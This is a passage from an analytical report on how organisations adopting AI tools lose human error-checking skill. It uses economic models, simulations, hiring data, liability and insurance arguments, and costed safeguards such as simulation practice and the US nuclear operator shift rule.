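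The cost of returning to human review can grow unnoticed as experienced staff leave. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues describe a similar risk, that a law might later require human review that a bank has already dismantled. In their example of a loan-approval role in Britain, bringing people back would cost €200,000. An organisation should therefore re-estimate this cost each year and not rely on its estimate from when it adopted the tool.

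The test also has to include enough errors to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 71%, which takes about 350 errors in each round by the formula used earlier for the claims office. A smaller pilot could easily lead the agency to the wrong decision.

The UK government recommends this kind of reasoning, known as real options analysis, for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse, but warns that guessed probabilities can make the results look more precise than they are. The even chance used here is a guess. If the agency thought skill was more than about 56% likely to hold, committing for five years would be better than a free pilot.

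### Rare errors that do great harm

Suppose one missed error in a thousand does $500,000 of harm and each of the others does $500. The average is still about $1,000, so the original calculation does not change. But over five years the agency should expect 3.3 severe errors if detection erodes, compared with two if it holds steady. In year five alone, the chance of at least one severe error is 58% with erosion and 33% without it.

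The UK government notes that confidence intervals and P90 values (estimates that only one case in ten should exceed) often fail to capture rare, extreme costs. It advises analysts to consider such risks in proportion to their importance, and decision makers to consider how much risk they are willing to take. A large department may be able to absorb a $500,000 loss that would close a small charity.

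A long-run average can also hide bad periods. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. During outages, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. The better checker reduces harm overall but concentrates the remaining harm in outages, when many things may be going wrong at once.

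Rare harms are also easy to leave out by accident. If the benefits agency estimated the average harm from 400 past missed errors, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of them was severe. The agency would then put the harm at $500 per error and reject the practice programme, which pays for itself only if the average is at least about $920. The true average is $1,000, so the programme would be worth having.

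## Deciding how much skill loss to accept, and who bears it

Some loss of skill can be worth accepting. In the last example, the benefits agency gained from its tool when each missed error caused $1,000 of harm, even if staff lost their whole advantage over untrained people after the first year. Several groups of researchers have modelled when an organisation should accept such a loss. In some of their models, one person decides to accept the loss and another bears it.

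### When losing skill pays

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker and a decision maker who chooses how much of the work to do with AI. The worker's output at any moment is

output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

In this model, u is the share of work done with AI, and S is the worker's skill, measured by what they would produce without AI. α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, and β is how much the user's own skill contributes to the AI-assisted work. The γ term makes each additional use of AI less valuable, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

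Skill follows the rule

yearly change in S = κ × [full skill × (1 − u) − S]

where κ is the speed at which people learn and forget. Someone who does half their work with AI drifts towards half of their full skill. With κ at 0.3, a person who handed over everything would keep about 74% of their skill after a year. That is close to the benefits agency's 70%, but a much slower loss than the 30% to 50% retention suggested earlier for skills that staff stop using.

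The simplest case is β = 1, where AI helps everyone equally. Using more AI then adds α to output now and lowers skill later. A decision maker who discounts the future at a yearly rate δ should adopt the tool only if α is greater than

κ × full skill / (δ + κ) = 0.3 × 1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75

with a discount rate of 0.1 and full skill of 1. Output stays above its old level in the long run only if α is greater than

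(2δ + κ) × full skill / (δ + κ) = (0.2 + 0.3) × 1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25

Between 0.75 and 1.25, adopting the tool is the right choice for this decision maker, even though the worker ends up less productive than before. The table shows the results for four values of α when γ is 1.

| α | Share of work done with AI | Output at first | Skill in the long run | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
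| 0.70 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.875 | 0.98 |
| 1.25 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1.50 | 37.5% | 1.42 | 0.625 | 1.05 |

At α = 1, output jumps by 11%, falls back to its starting level after about seven years, and then settles 1.6% below that level. The decision maker still gains about 16% of one year's output overall, because the gains come first and discounting gives them more weight than the later losses. Warning the decision maker about skill loss would not change their mind, because they have already taken it into account.

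The long-run shortfall in output can be a poor guide to how much skill workers have lost. If γ is 0.15, a value Caosun and Aral use in some of their charts, a worker with α = 1 does 83% of the work with AI. The worker's output ends up 10% lower, but their skill falls by five-sixths. An organisation that needs that skill in an outage should look at the fall in skill.

### A manager with a shorter horizon

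A manager may have left before the loss of skill shows up in the results. Caosun and Aral represent this with a discount rate of 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years, compared with 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career. When AI helps everyone equally, the manager's rate moves the two thresholds to about 0.48 and 1.52. The manager adopts weaker tools than the worker would, and uses any given tool more heavily.

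With α = 0.9 and γ still at 1, workers choosing for themselves would do 7.5% of their work with the tool and gain about 6% of a year's output over their career. The manager would set the share at 21%, which is a gain of 14% of a year's output by the manager's reckoning but a loss of 13% at the worker's discount rate. Caosun and Aral call this outcome, in which the worker would have been better off without the AI, the augmentation trap.

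The same conflict arises when the tool rewards expertise. In one of their examples, with β = 1.3 and α = 0.8, the manager has AI do 26% of the work, while the worker would have chosen 14%. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 under the manager's choice and would settle at 0.86 under the worker's.

These calculations assume that the worker's reward rises and falls with output, but a salaried worker's pay might not change for years. Workers can also be the impatient ones, for instance when a promotion depends on this quarter's results.

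When AI helps beginners more than experts (β below 1), a worker's starting skill can matter a great deal. In another example, where full skill is 5, workers who start above about 1.67 stop using the AI and eventually reach full skill, while those who start below it hand all their work to the AI and end up with no skill. A more impatient manager raises this threshold, so some juniors who would have become experts never do.

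### A better checker and a weaker fallback

An organisation can also choose to let its error-checking skill decline even when nobody's interests conflict. In the simulation by Gan and Gan described earlier, the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. A better automated checker catches most of what staff would have caught, so extra human skill prevents fewer errors and the organisation funds less practice.

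| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Caught when an outage starts | Caught after 5 periods | Caught after 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the most informative checker does worst when an outage starts, but it still has the lowest total expected cost. For organisations that start with the same level of skill, the expected cost of practice, training and harm is 1.835 per period with the least informative checker and 0.701 with the most informative one. These figures are simulated and can't be used to forecast a real office's detection rate.

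As a rough check, suppose staff never rebuilt their skill during an outage, so that every period of it was as bad as the first. The best checker would still let through fewer errors overall than the worst one unless it was down more than about 19% of the time. That would be an extraordinary failure rate for most office software. The case for keeping more skill is strongest where errors during an outage do unusual harm, or where the organisation has promised a minimum detection rate at all times.

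The result also depends on the checker replacing human skill. Some tools produce warnings that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool could make expertise more valuable. An office can look for this in its own tests by seeing whether its best unaided reviewers (those with the highest d') also gain the most from the checker.

### More capable, more reliable and more tempting to ignore

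*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress that suppliers tend to describe as one: capability, or how good the AI's work is when it functions, and reliability, or how often it functions. The paper models a firm that can keep workers involved in tasks the AI does better. This reduces output today but preserves the workers' skill for when the AI fails.

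If the workers can't leave, an expected rise in the AI's capability has no effect on how much skill the firm should preserve, because staff skill matters only when the AI is out of action, and its capability makes no difference then. An expected rise in reliability does reduce how much skill the firm should preserve, because it will need its staff as a fallback less often. A claims office should therefore cut practice only if it has evidence that a new version of its tool fails less often, including on unusual claims, and not just that it writes better drafts on ordinary ones.

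Reliability also makes skill harder to keep. In Singh and colleagues' model, the share of work that must involve the worker to hold skill steady is

share = e / (l × f + e)

where e is the rate at which skill erodes, l the rate at which people learn, and f how often the AI fails. With the rates they use in one illustration (0.3 for erosion and 0.5 for learning), the share is 57% if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, uses the same formula with different rates and gets 75% for software development and 92% for radiology, where he assumes that the AI fails less often.

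These shares look prohibitive because they assume that people learn from their work only to the extent that the AI fails. Staff can also learn by practising on old claims with known answers, however reliable the AI is.

More AI can lower an organisation's productivity even while it helps every worker at their current level of skill. Suppose that skilled staff complete 10 cases a day without AI and 11 with it, and unskilled staff complete 5 and 6. If 80% of staff are skilled before the AI arrives, the average is 9. If only half are still skilled after some years of using it, the average is 8.5. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) conclude in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* that this happens only if skill responds more strongly to AI use than output does, and decays quickly. They think the problem is unlikely for foundational skills, which people barely forget, and more likely for advanced or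 newly learned ones.

Aouad and colleagues find that the same result can also occur without any loss of skill. As in the model behind the recruiter experiment, people may put in less effort when the AI's good answers improve. If the AI still fails just as often, people do worse work when it fails, and the extra losses can outweigh the gains from better answers.

An employer might hope to prevent this with pay. Suppose that careful checking of a claim costs a reviewer effort they value at £2, and raises the chance of catching an error from 50% to 90%. If the office pays a bonus for each decision that turns out to be right, the bonus has to be at least

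£2 / (AI error rate × 0.4)

That is £167 when 3% of drafts are wrong, £500 when 1% are and about £1,670 when 0.3% are, compared with £8 for the reviewer's twelve minutes. The office would make this payment on nearly every claim, since nearly every decision is right whether or not anyone checked it.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may delay a better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept its failures, or prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people alert. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends the result to any scheme that pays only for observed accuracy. Under such a scheme, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026),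 Athey and colleagues showed in 2020 that people have less reason to gather information when an AI usually makes the decision, so an organisation may do better to leave the decision with a person even if the AI predicts more accurately.

This calculation assumes the reviewer cares only about money and effort, but many real reviewers also take pride in their work. The arithmetic also changes if the office rewards people for catching seeded errors, because the office decides how common those are. Bastani and Cachon's work suggests another option, which is to use an AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks. Such an AI is cheaper to oversee than one that fails rarely and at random, because people know where to look.

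### Testing the assumptions

Caosun and Aral assume the AI's ability stays fixed, which is hard to defend over seven years. If that ability, α, rose from 1.0 to 1.5 before output fell back to its starting level, output would end up 5% higher in the long run instead of 1.6% lower. But skill would fall further, from 0.875 to 0.625. Progress in AI therefore weakens the argument that skill loss will reduce output, but strengthens the argument that it will leave people poorly prepared to work without AI.

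*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) examines the effect of a more capable AI in a different model, where people rely on AI more whenever it outperforms them. Each person ends up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and wholly reliant on the AI. With a more capable AI, more starting points lead to the second outcome, but a wholly reliant person performs exactly as well as the AI does. The paper measures performance as a loss, which is zero for a perfect worker. A wholly reliant person's loss is 0.25 if the AI's ability is half of the maximum and 0.01 if it is nine-tenths. A better AI therefore leaves more people unskilled, but each of them performs better as long as the AI stays available.

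Both models also begin with a single skill. A programmer who forgets the details of a language may become better at designing systems or judging AI output, and Caosun and Aral acknowledge that such gains could outweigh the loss. Huang and Vishnoi found the same two outcomes when they allowed for several skills and for learning from the AI. They didn't fit their model to data, so their result makes the pattern more plausible but doesn't show how common it is. For an office worried about missed errors, a new skill helps offset the loss only if it helps staff catch those errors.

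Caosun and Aral assume that using AI never builds the skill it replaces. That assumption is wrong for some tools, because the call-centre agents described earlier still worked faster when their assistant failed than they had before they started using it. If staff learn from the AI, the organisation gets more output and more skill, so it doesn't have to trade one for the other.

Finally, the decision maker in this model knows how fast skill fades, but almost no employer does. If κ were 0.1, the range in which adoption is worthwhile but lowers long-run output would run from 0.5 to 1.5. If κ were 1.2, so that only 30% of an unused skill survived a year, the range would shrink to between 0.92 and 1.08. It shrinks because the loss arrives sooner, so a careful decision maker rejects the weaker tools, and because the model assumes that people who forget quickly also relearn quickly. That assumption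 may fail for an office whose experienced staff have left.

Ignoring the decay altogether reduces output far more than misjudging it slightly. With α = 0.9 and κ back at 0.3, an informed decision maker has AI do 7.5% of the work, and output ends about 1% lower. One who assumes that skill never fades, as most business cases for AI do, has it do 45%, and output ends about 25% lower. After discounting, the second decision maker loses the equivalent of 1.35 years' output.

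### Customers and workers

An organisation can make the right choice for itself and still cause a net loss overall. Suppose each missed error at the benefits agency does $4,000 of harm, and the agency bears 20% of it through appeals and corrections. Over five years, the agency would record a gain of about $2.58 million from its AI tool. Including the harm to applicants would turn that gain into a net loss of $0.97 million.

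The agency would also turn down the practice programme described earlier, even though it works. The programme pays for itself only if each missed error costs the agency at least about $920, and here each one costs $800. With the programme, the agency and its applicants would together gain about $0.47 million from the tool.

In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with the intermediate checker catches 50% of errors at the start of an outage if it bears all the harm, and 23% if it bears 30% of the harm. It pays for no practice or training if its share of the harm is below 6.1%, or below 3.4% if outages tend to persist.

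Skill loss affects workers differently, because they take their skills, or the lack of them, to their next job. Caosun and Aral compare a software engineer in a city full of employers with one in a company town. The engineer in the city has more to lose from a job that erodes their coding ability, but can also refuse it more easily. An employer who ignores that loss will use more AI than the engineer would choose, even if both value the future equally.

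Even workers who keep their skills may struggle to prove it when AI makes everyone's work look good. Bauer describes a study by Galdin and Silbert (2025) of an online labour market. A well-written application helped to predict whether a freelancer would finish the job before language models arrived, but predicted almost nothing afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimated that without this signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

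An analyst should keep skill loss separate from a fall in the price of the skill. If AI does a task so cheaply that nobody will pay a person for it, the people who trained for that task lose income even if practice keeps their skills intact. A cost-benefit analysis of the whole economy should also set their loss against the gain to whoever now gets the work done for less.

### Other employers

The economist Gary Becker explained in 1962 why firms are reluctant to pay for general training, which is equally useful to other employers. Once a worker has it, any competitor will pay them what they are now worth. The firm that trained them has to match that wage, so it earns no return on the training. Becker concluded that trainees would pay for general training themselves, by accepting lower wages while they learn, and that employers and workers would share the cost of training only if it was useful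 in just one firm.

Keeping reviewers in practice is partly general training. Any insurer can use the ability to read a policy and spot an exclusion, but knowledge of the mistakes one office's tool tends to make is less widely useful. Losing even a small share of the benefit when staff leave can be enough to discourage an employer from providing practice. In the benefits agency's programme, if each error does $1,000 of harm and the agency bears all of it, the agency gains only $36,000 from practice over five years. It would lose money on the programme if departing staff took away more than about 8% of the benefit.

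Becker assumed a competitive labour market. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later showed that firms will pay for some general training when other employers can't easily bid a trained worker's wage up to what the worker is worth to the firm. Where few employers compete for workers, firms may therefore keep their staff in better practice than Becker's argument implies.

Singh and colleagues add that workers' ability to leave can also lead a firm to invest more in their skills. Many employers use fixed salary bands, so they can't easily compete on pay, but they can offer a job that builds skill. In the model, a firm whose workers can't leave invests most in the least skilled, who cost the least to bring up to a usable standard. When workers can leave, the firm has a reason to invest in the more skilled, who care most about what a job will teach them. That can shift investment from the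 bottom of the skill range to the top. If workers care little about what they would learn, Becker's effect is stronger and the firm invests less than it would if they couldn't leave.

A firm that competes for talent this way may end up with a few excellent reviewers and many who couldn't cope in an outage. Whether that is a good fallback depends on how much work staff must do by hand during an outage.

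### Junior hiring and the supply of experts

Employers can also avoid the cost of training by hiring fewer beginners. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) analysed American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, and a year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

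The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to support their work. This pattern fits the idea that AI is taking over the work that once trained beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe it without claiming to prove its cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires.

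Meng and Chen (2026) give further grounds for caution in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In public employment records up to late 2025, they found that young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16%, after allowing for trends among older workers and in other industries. The same comparison gives about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, both long before generative AI. In a household survey running to September 2026, one method shows a fall of about 12%, and another shows a fall of only 2%, which could be chance.

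Studies of what employers did with AI have also had conflicting results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used records on 65 million workers at 280,000 firms and found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior hiring sharply, while their senior employment barely changed. But Meng and Chen cite Danish research that found no such decline linked to adoption, and another study in which firms that adopted GitHub Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes job-posting data from Iscenko and Millet, in which junior and senior vacancies in occupations exposed to AI fell roughly in parallel from their peak in spring 2022.

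There is good evidence that young Americans are finding it harder to get into these occupations, but much weaker evidence on how much of that is due to AI. The future supply of experts depends less on the cause than on how long the difficulty lasts, because beginners who aren't hired don't learn the job, whether the reason is AI or a recession. The cause still matters for predicting how long it will last, since hiring usually recovers after a recession.

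Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes the decline as a coordination failure. Each firm saves money by hiring fewer juniors and expects to recruit experienced people later. If every firm does this, too few experienced people will be available, and no firm can solve the problem alone.

The shortage would build slowly. In a profession where 4% of experts retire each year and new ones normally replace them, a lasting 19% fall in the number of newcomers reaching expert level would leave about 6% fewer experts after ten years and 12% fewer after twenty-five. Both periods would start only when the smaller cohorts finished training, which might itself take a decade. An appraisal covering five or ten years would therefore miss nearly all of this cost.

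Fewer experts might be enough in the future. If AI can do most senior work by the time today's juniors are ready for it, training them for it now would waste several years of their lives. An employer can handle this uncertainty better than a whole profession can, because it can estimate how many people it will need to check its own systems in five years and count how many of its juniors are on track to be able to do that.

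### Moving the costs back to the decision maker

Liability makes an organisation pay for harm to outsiders. At $4,000 of harm per error, the benefits agency would start paying for practice once it bore about 23% of the harm, and would reject the tool without practice only if it bore more than 78%. Modest liability can therefore protect applicants without stopping the agency from using AI. If practice raised the yearly retention rate to 80% instead of 85%, the agency would start paying for practice once it bore about 37% of the harm.

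However, few people recover their full loss. If one applicant in four proves a mistake and gets full compensation, the agency bears 25% of the harm on average. A contract could make up for this by setting damages at four times the loss. But Bauer notes that courts in Britain and the United States may refuse to enforce damages they regard as a penalty, and that small claims are often not worth bringing. In some services, the state or a shared compensation fund pays instead of the provider. Better records of what the AI produced and what the reviewer changed would help more people prove their case without raising the damages.

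Liability can also help customers choose. A firm whose staff can still catch errors when the AI fails expects to pay out less often, so it can afford to promise more compensation than a firm whose staff can't. Customers could then treat a generous promise as evidence of skill they can't inspect. Bauer examined ten combinations of occupation and contract type in Britain and the United States, and found that damages could be set high enough for this to work in only two, British software development and British audit. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy and describes these results as illustrations, not estimates of what the law does in practice.

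Insurance weakens the incentive to practise unless the premium depends on skill. If every insured office pays the same premium, one that stops practising saves the cost of practice and leaves the insurer to pay for its extra errors. An insurer could offer a discount to offices whose reviewers do well in regular tests with seeded errors. For the benefits agency, the discount would have to exceed the $100,000 a year that practice costs. The insurer could afford it, since the errors prevented over five years would have done about $1.87 million of harm. But practice prevents no errors in the first year, so an insurer selling one-year policies might give the discount and lose the customer before seeing any benefit. A policy lasting several years would avoid this. A simpler way to keep some of the loss with the office is a large excess, the part of each claim that the office pays itself.

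Inside the organisation, a manager may leave before the costs of skill loss appear. Caosun and Aral suggest withholding part of a manager's bonus, or reclaiming it later, if the people they supervised lose their skills. This would require a fair test of those skills. The organisation would also need a test result from the day the manager left, because otherwise it could punish the manager for losses caused by a successor.

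Employers who lose trained staff to competitors can share the cost of training. Suppose it costs £60,000 to turn a beginner into a competent claims reviewer, who is then worth an extra £90,000 to whichever insurer employs them. If half of trainees leave for a competitor, an insurer expects to get back only £45,000 per trainee and won't train anyone, even though the industry would gain £30,000 from each one. A fund that all insurers pay into could refund part of the cost to the insurer that does the training. Any refund above £15,000 per trainee would make training worthwhile.

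Such a fund would also pay for some training that insurers would have done anyway, and insurers would have an incentive to label routine work as training. Paying the refund only when a trainee passes an unaided test would reduce this mislabelling. The fund's managers would still have to guess which skills insurers will need in ten years.

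## Choosing safeguards and paying for them

Liability, insurance and shared training funds can give an organisation a reason to protect its staff's ability to catch errors, but the organisation still has to decide which safeguards to pay for. The safeguards below protect against different losses, so it should first find out which loss it has. The costs are for the hypothetical claims office, where each of a dozen reviewers spends 12 minutes per AI draft and would need 30 minutes to settle the same claim without the draft.

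| Safeguard | What it protects | Cost to the claims office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular unaided work | Skills that reviewers already have | About £65,000 a year for 56 hours per reviewer each quarter | Pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely, but nobody has tested a minimum for people who review AI |
| Simulation | Spotting errors and handling rare faults | About £15,000 a year for one day per reviewer each quarter, plus preparation | Good for specific clinical skills |
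| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Independent judgement | About £33,000 a year for a five-minute judgement on one claim in ten | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment, with no long-term results |
| Staged access for beginners | The chance to learn the job | About £3,600 per recruit for 300 unaided claims | Some employers use it, but its effect on later checking is unknown |
| Second automated checker | Detection while the first checker is down | The supplier's price | Depends on how many errors both checkers miss |
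| Slowing or stopping work | People whom missed errors would harm | The cost of delay | Works only if someone notices the failure and the work can wait |

### Unaided work and simulation

The office loses only part of the time a reviewer spends working without the AI, because the reviewer is still settling claims. In 56 hours, a reviewer settles 112 claims unaided. These would have taken about 22 hours with the AI, so the office loses 34 hours. It loses all the time a reviewer spends on old claims in a simulation, because that work settles no claims.

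Simulation offers much more practice at catching errors, though. When 3% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer sees an error about once every seven hours. If half the drafts in a simulation are wrong, the reviewer sees about 20 in a day, as many as in 133 hours of ordinary review. But reviewers may come to expect far more errors than occur in real work, so some sessions should use the real error rate.

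Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that an organisation has to check, task by task, whether its exercises cover the range of cases people meet in routine work. For example, a simulation built from last year's claims won't prepare anyone for a new kind of policy.

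The choice between dedicated training and routine practice also depends on how much skill an office needs to maintain. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the first units of skill cost less than a sixth as much through training as through practice, but training becomes more expensive as an organisation does more of it. An office that needs only a little skill in reserve might therefore rely on training alone. Gan and Gan assumed these costs, so an office would need to compare its own costs.

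### The US nuclear rule

American nuclear regulation requires a minimum amount of on-the-job practice, along with tests and simulation. Under federal rules in the eCFR, a power-reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short can return only after 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and all shift-handover procedures.

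Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years. Every year they practise events such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and every two years they practise others, such as a malfunction in an automatic control system. They can practise on a simulator if it reproduces the plant closely enough. If they fail the tests, the regulator can require more training before they return to work.

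The shift minimum counts time in the job, whether or not the automation is running. A claims reviewer who approved AI drafts all day could meet an equivalent rule without ever calculating a payment, so an office that copied only the shift count would do little to preserve its reviewers' skills. The annual events and tests come closer to what the office needs, because operators have to show that they can handle situations that rarely come up in ordinary work.

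Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three parts of the rule: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs. With the retention rate and skill scores from the tests described earlier, the calculation is

hours of practice per period = (1 − q) × required skill / skill gained per hour

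where q is the retention rate. Suppose a team needs a skill score of 2.46, keeps 85% of its skill each quarter and gains 0.02 from each hour of practice. It needs about 18 hours a quarter to stay level. If the office knows only that q lies between 70% and 93%, the answer could be anywhere from 9 to 37 hours. It could start near the top of that range and cut back if later tests show that skill is holding up.

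The nuclear rule shows that an industry can run such a system, but not that seven shifts is the right number. The minimum for operators of non-power reactors, such as those used for research, is only four hours a quarter. An office could similarly set a higher minimum for reviewers who handle its most expensive claims. It should specify the skill as well as the hours, since the takeoff-and-landing rule for pilots is weak on this point.

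### Judging first and learning first

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's draft addresses automation bias directly. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one in which people decided first. The designs reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less than ordinary explanations of the advice. An office that adopts such a rule can therefore expect complaints and some attempts to get round it.

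If working out a payment takes five minutes, applying the rule to all 100,000 claims would cost about £333,000 a year, more than the AI tool itself. The software could instead hide the draft on a random tenth of claims until the reviewer has entered a figure. This would also give the office about 10,000 unaided judgements a year to compare with the final decisions, so it could see whether reviewers were becoming less accurate between formal tests.

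Beginners need a different arrangement because they have no skill to maintain. Singh and colleagues list measures that institutions already use, including areas where nobody may use AI and a minimum number of unaided cases before people get access. They give the example of Shell, which requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI. They don't compare these measures in their model, so an employer still has to find out which one works.

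A fixed number of unaided claims is easy to enforce, but some recruits will learn the job after 100 and others will need 500. The office could set a minimum of 100 and then give access to each recruit who passes an unaided test. It should keep testing recruits afterwards to catch any loss of skill.

### The cost of guaranteeing a detection rate

An organisation that minimises its average costs may leave its staff with very little skill at catching errors when the automated checker fails. It can instead promise a minimum detection rate and keep staff skilled enough to meet it at any time. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of guaranteeing that staff catch at least 50% of errors whenever the checker fails.

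| Checker | Lowest expected cost per period | Extra cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 1.835 | 0 |
| Intermediate | 1.203 | 0 |
| Most informative | 0.701 | 0.106 |

With the two weaker checkers, the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strongest one, the guarantee adds about 15% to the organisation's costs, bringing the total to about 0.81. That is still a third less than the total with the intermediate checker.

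A guarantee also doesn't require anyone to forecast how often the checker will fail, which few organisations can do from their own records. It protects against bad timing as well. Without a guarantee, the organisation with the strongest checker is at its most vulnerable when an outage begins. A fraudster who learned that an insurer's checker was down could submit false claims that day.

The 15% is based on assumed costs and a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time. An organisation with a more reliable checker would choose to keep less skill, so the same guarantee would probably raise its costs by a larger percentage. The guarantee would also be more expensive, relative to the benefit, for an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors. That organisation would pay an extra 0.030, 0.117 or 0.190 per period, depending on the checker, so it has a reason to resist the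 guarantee unless a customer or regulator insists.

To meet a stricter promise, such as catching 99% of errors during an outage while querying 5% of correct work, staff would need 6.3 times the skill that the organisation with the intermediate checker keeps. Few offices could justify that, and most would do better to combine a modest human reserve with other protections.

### Getting through an outage

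Staff can catch more errors without extra skill by querying more drafts. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when an outage starts, staff at the organisation with the strongest checker catch 21.5% of errors if they query 5% of correct work and 50.6% if they query 20%.

For the claims office, that would mean about 17 needless queries for each extra error caught. If a colleague spends half an hour on each query, every extra error caught costs about £350. That is worth paying to catch an expensive error, provided the colleague can recognise it. If the whole team has lost the skill of spotting errors, the colleague may approve the bad draft too, so the office should keep a few well-practised people to settle queries.

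A backup checker can help even if it is much weaker than the main one. Suppose the same organisation, with its staff at 21.5%, has a backup as good as the least informative checker in the simulation. If the backup and the staff make independent mistakes, together they would catch about 53% of errors while querying 5% of correct work, and about 81% while querying 20%. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, the 53% would fall to 44%, barely more than the backup would catch alone. The organisation should therefore choose a backup that works from different sources, and test it on errors that the main checker misses.

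The simplest response is to stop until the checker returns. The claims office handles about 1,900 claims a week, of which 58 have wrong drafts. Its staff would catch 21.5% of these and miss about 45. Waiting is better if a missed error does more than about 43 times as much harm as making one claimant wait a week. A hospital treating an emergency can't wait, and neither can a software team whose service is failing.

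### When human skill isn't worth its upkeep

If a cheap backup and a short delay can protect people from most errors, an organisation may reasonably ask why it should pay to maintain human skill at all. Current AI models can be excellent checkers. In the test by Peh and colleagues described earlier, a model with access to the source corrected every planted error in every run. People also don't always improve on what a good AI can do alone. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 trial in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

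Companies already run some services this way. Singh and colleagues note that Waymo's cars complete trips without a driver and have lower crash rates than human benchmarks. A remote specialist gives guidance when a car meets an ambiguous road, so the company needs some human skill but not a practised driver in every car.

The claims office can estimate whether its reserve is worth the money. Suppose its checker catches nearly everything but fails for a month once every ten years, and about 250 drafts are wrong in that month. If practised staff would catch 80% of them and unpractised staff 20%, practised staff would catch 150 more errors, or 15 a year on average. The reserve costs £65,000 a year, which is about £4,300 for each extra error caught. For ordinary claims that could wait a month, the office should probably save the money and plan to stop work while the checker is down.

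The answer changes when automated checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each catch 90% of the office's 3,000 wrong drafts, so the first misses 300. If their mistakes are independent, the second misses 30 of those, but if it misses half of them, 150 get through. Adding a third model of the same kind may not help much. A person who works from the original policy could catch some of these errors. But a reviewer who learned the job from the AI's drafts may have learned its mistakes too, so the office should test whether its staff catch what the checkers miss.

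The office should also keep some experts for unfamiliar cases. If a new kind of policy makes the checker unreliable, the backup may fail for the same reason, and nobody may know that work should stop. People may not do better, as the airline pilots showed when their instruments failed in unexpected ways. The office can find out whether its experts do better by testing them on the first claims of each new kind. It could also spend about £16,000 a year to keep up the skills of three of its twelve reviewers, and give them the claims where a mistake would do most harm.

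Some of the skills worth keeping may differ from those reviewers use now. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes checking individual outputs from monitoring how a system performs over time and correcting its design. If automated checkers take over individual claims, an insurer may need fewer claims reviewers but still need people who can design a fair test of those checkers. The insurer can't assume that designing such tests will get easier as AI improves, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

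In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker can increase the value of human skill, rather than reduce it, when staff may query less than about 2.3% of correct work and are catching fewer than half of errors. The checker and the staff's own skill then each supply part of the evidence staff need before they can query a draft. This exception disappears once the checker can catch half of the errors with almost no human help, which a good checker should be able to do.

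### Scoring the risk instead of pricing it

An organisation that can't put a price on lost skill may prefer to score it. The protocol that Rodríguez Arias and colleagues published in July 2026 tests a job role against five gates in order and stops at the first one the role fails.

| Gate | What it considers | Passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Savings from automation | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
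| 2 | Loss of tacit knowledge | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3 | Loss of resilience, such as having no manual backup | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 4 | Legal exposure | Score below 0.70 | AI does the work, a person supervises |
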